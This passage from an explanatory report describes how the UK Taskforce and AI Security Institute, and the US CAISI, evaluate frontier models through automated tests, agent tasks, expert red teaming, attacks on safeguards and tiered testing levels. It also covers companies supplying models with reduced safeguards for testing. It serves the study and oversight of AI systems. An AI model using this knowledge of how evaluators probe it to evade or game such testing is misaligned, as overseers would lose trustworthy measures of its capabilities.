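| Center for AI Safety | Links with other researchers | Scientific support |
| OpenMined | Software for research across governments and AI organisations | Access and infrastructure |

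The last column classifies the work based on brief descriptions. The government's announcements did not include the test designs, so it is unclear, for example, whether Faculty compared novices who used a chatbot with a control group.

Most of the outside work concerned dangerous capabilities, the area where public tests were weakest. The Taskforce followed much of the advice in the extreme-risks paper from May, which recommended that governments invest in outside evaluators. It said it used partners because it did not need to start from scratch or work alone. This was sensible, since it had few staff and the summit was only weeks away.

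The partners were outside the big AI companies but had close ties to them. ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had directed OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex. Paul Christiano, a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, had run a research team at OpenAI before founding ARC. These ties brought experience that few others had, but they also meant that the people checking the companies' work had often learned their methods at those companies.

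The progress reports do not name HELM, BIG-bench or any other academic suite, and they do not explain why. The Taskforce may have used them without saying so. If it did not, one likely reason is that HELM did not cover weapons or hacking, two of the risks the Taskforce was set up to study. But ministers could have used HELM to compare models' accuracy and bias at a small cost in fees. The reports also describe no test of how well chatbots answered the public's questions about government services, and do not explain why, although the April plan had promised pilots in public services within six months.

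Public red teaming had a clearer route into government. The White House had supported the DEF CON challenge, and in October the Taskforce recruited the challenge's leader, Rumman Chowdhury, to work on social evaluations and safety infrastructure.

For the November summit, the Taskforce planned 10-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. They were meant to raise awareness and encourage governments to act together. To show how often a model fails or how it compares with competing models, the Taskforce would have needed the repeated tests and controls that the example's team began building in January.

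The Taskforce was also preparing for work that no API customer could do. The companies had promised deeper access to their models, and the Taskforce arranged computing power for fine-tuning and interpretability research through the prime minister's data science team. It then supported the construction of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, for experiments that needed more computing power. The computers were immediately useful for studying open-weight models, but using them on closed models depended on the companies keeping their promise.

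### How the British institute tests models

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By its third progress report in early 2024, AISI had begun testing models before release, and nine companies had agreed to government testing before and after release. In its next report, AISI said its technical team had more than 30 researchers, compared with one in the department in June 2023. In June 2026, AISI listed more than 100 technical staff.

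AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods it had settled on after about a year. The institute tested for misuse, effects on people and society, autonomous action and weak safeguards. To do this, it combined four kinds of evaluation:

- Automated question sets, where a model marks the replies using rules written by experts. Researchers check this marking against scores given by people.
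- Agent tasks, such as "capture the flag", where the agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system.
- Expert red teaming, where specialists either work through the steps of a defined crime or explore how far the model can get towards a broad goal, such as making a lot of money.
- Human studies, which compare people using a model with people using existing tools such as internet search.

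The human studies include a control group, which the MIT class on biological risks lacked. These studies are slow, so AISI uses them to learn which model abilities are worrying in practice, then looks for those abilities with cheaper automated tests. This works only if the automated results predict what people can do with the model. AISI treats that as an open question and advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

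Companies often give evaluators little time before a release, so AISI piloted three levels of testing:

| Level | Main methods | Time needed | When AISI would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report | To look quickly for possible concerns |
| 2 | Manual elicitation, new attacks and some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | When level 1 suggests an important increase in capability |
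| 3 | Full expert red teaming, and sometimes human studies | Several weeks | After a large jump or worrying results at level 2 |

AISI described these levels as a goal rather than a finished procedure. Their main weakness is that a mistake at level 1 can prevent the later tests. If level 1 catches 80% of dangerous models and level 2 catches 90% of those passed on to it, together they catch only 72%. AISI could reduce this risk by setting a low threshold for moving to level 2, but it would then spend more time testing harmless models.

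The institute also changed how it interpreted scores. It started mapping the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and planned to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. ARC's 2023 tests had not linked scores to decisions in this way. AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area did not show that the model was harmless in the others.

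AISI looks for a model's limits by trying different prompts and settings, fine-tuning, attacks on safeguards and additional software tools. It uses separate tasks for this work and for the final test, because testers might otherwise tune the model to the test questions and overestimate its abilities. AISI acknowledged that it was still far from being able to claim it had found the most a determined user could achieve.

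AISI wrote its tests with Inspect, its own software, and announced in its *Fourth progress report* in 2024 that it had released Inspect for free. Inspect can run conversations and agents as well as question sets, and it can use a model to mark answers. In October 2023, after its own trouble with BIG-bench, Anthropic had urged governments to pay for software that made existing evaluations easy to install and run. A small team starting today could use Inspect and spend more of its first months on the questions.

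AISI still studies open-weight models. In July 2026, it reported on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber capabilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI considers the science too immature to certify models as safe. It sees its evaluations as a way to check companies' claims, improve their safeguards and prepare the government for new risks. A company could still present a government test as an endorsement, so the institute needs to publish which risks it did and did not test for.

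### The American centre and its agreements

The United States later set up its own AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST. NIST had already run independent tests of commercial face recognition systems, which exposed higher error rates for women and people of color and put pressure on suppliers to improve. Anthropic cited these tests in its 2023 advice to policymakers and recommended more funding for NIST and a similar public ranking for AI safety. Such a ranking would make companies easier to compare, but it would also encourage them to prepare for the test, as they had with public benchmarks.

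In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which followed the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said that independent and rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI's implications for national security.

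The new agreements cover testing before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards. The specialists in the example would have needed such a version in April 2023 to tell whether the model was refusing to answer or didn't know the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, including some of unreleased models. That number shows that testing had become routine, but it is little evidence of how thorough each assessment was.

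Companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The scope of its testing can therefore change if companies become less willing to take part or if the government changes.
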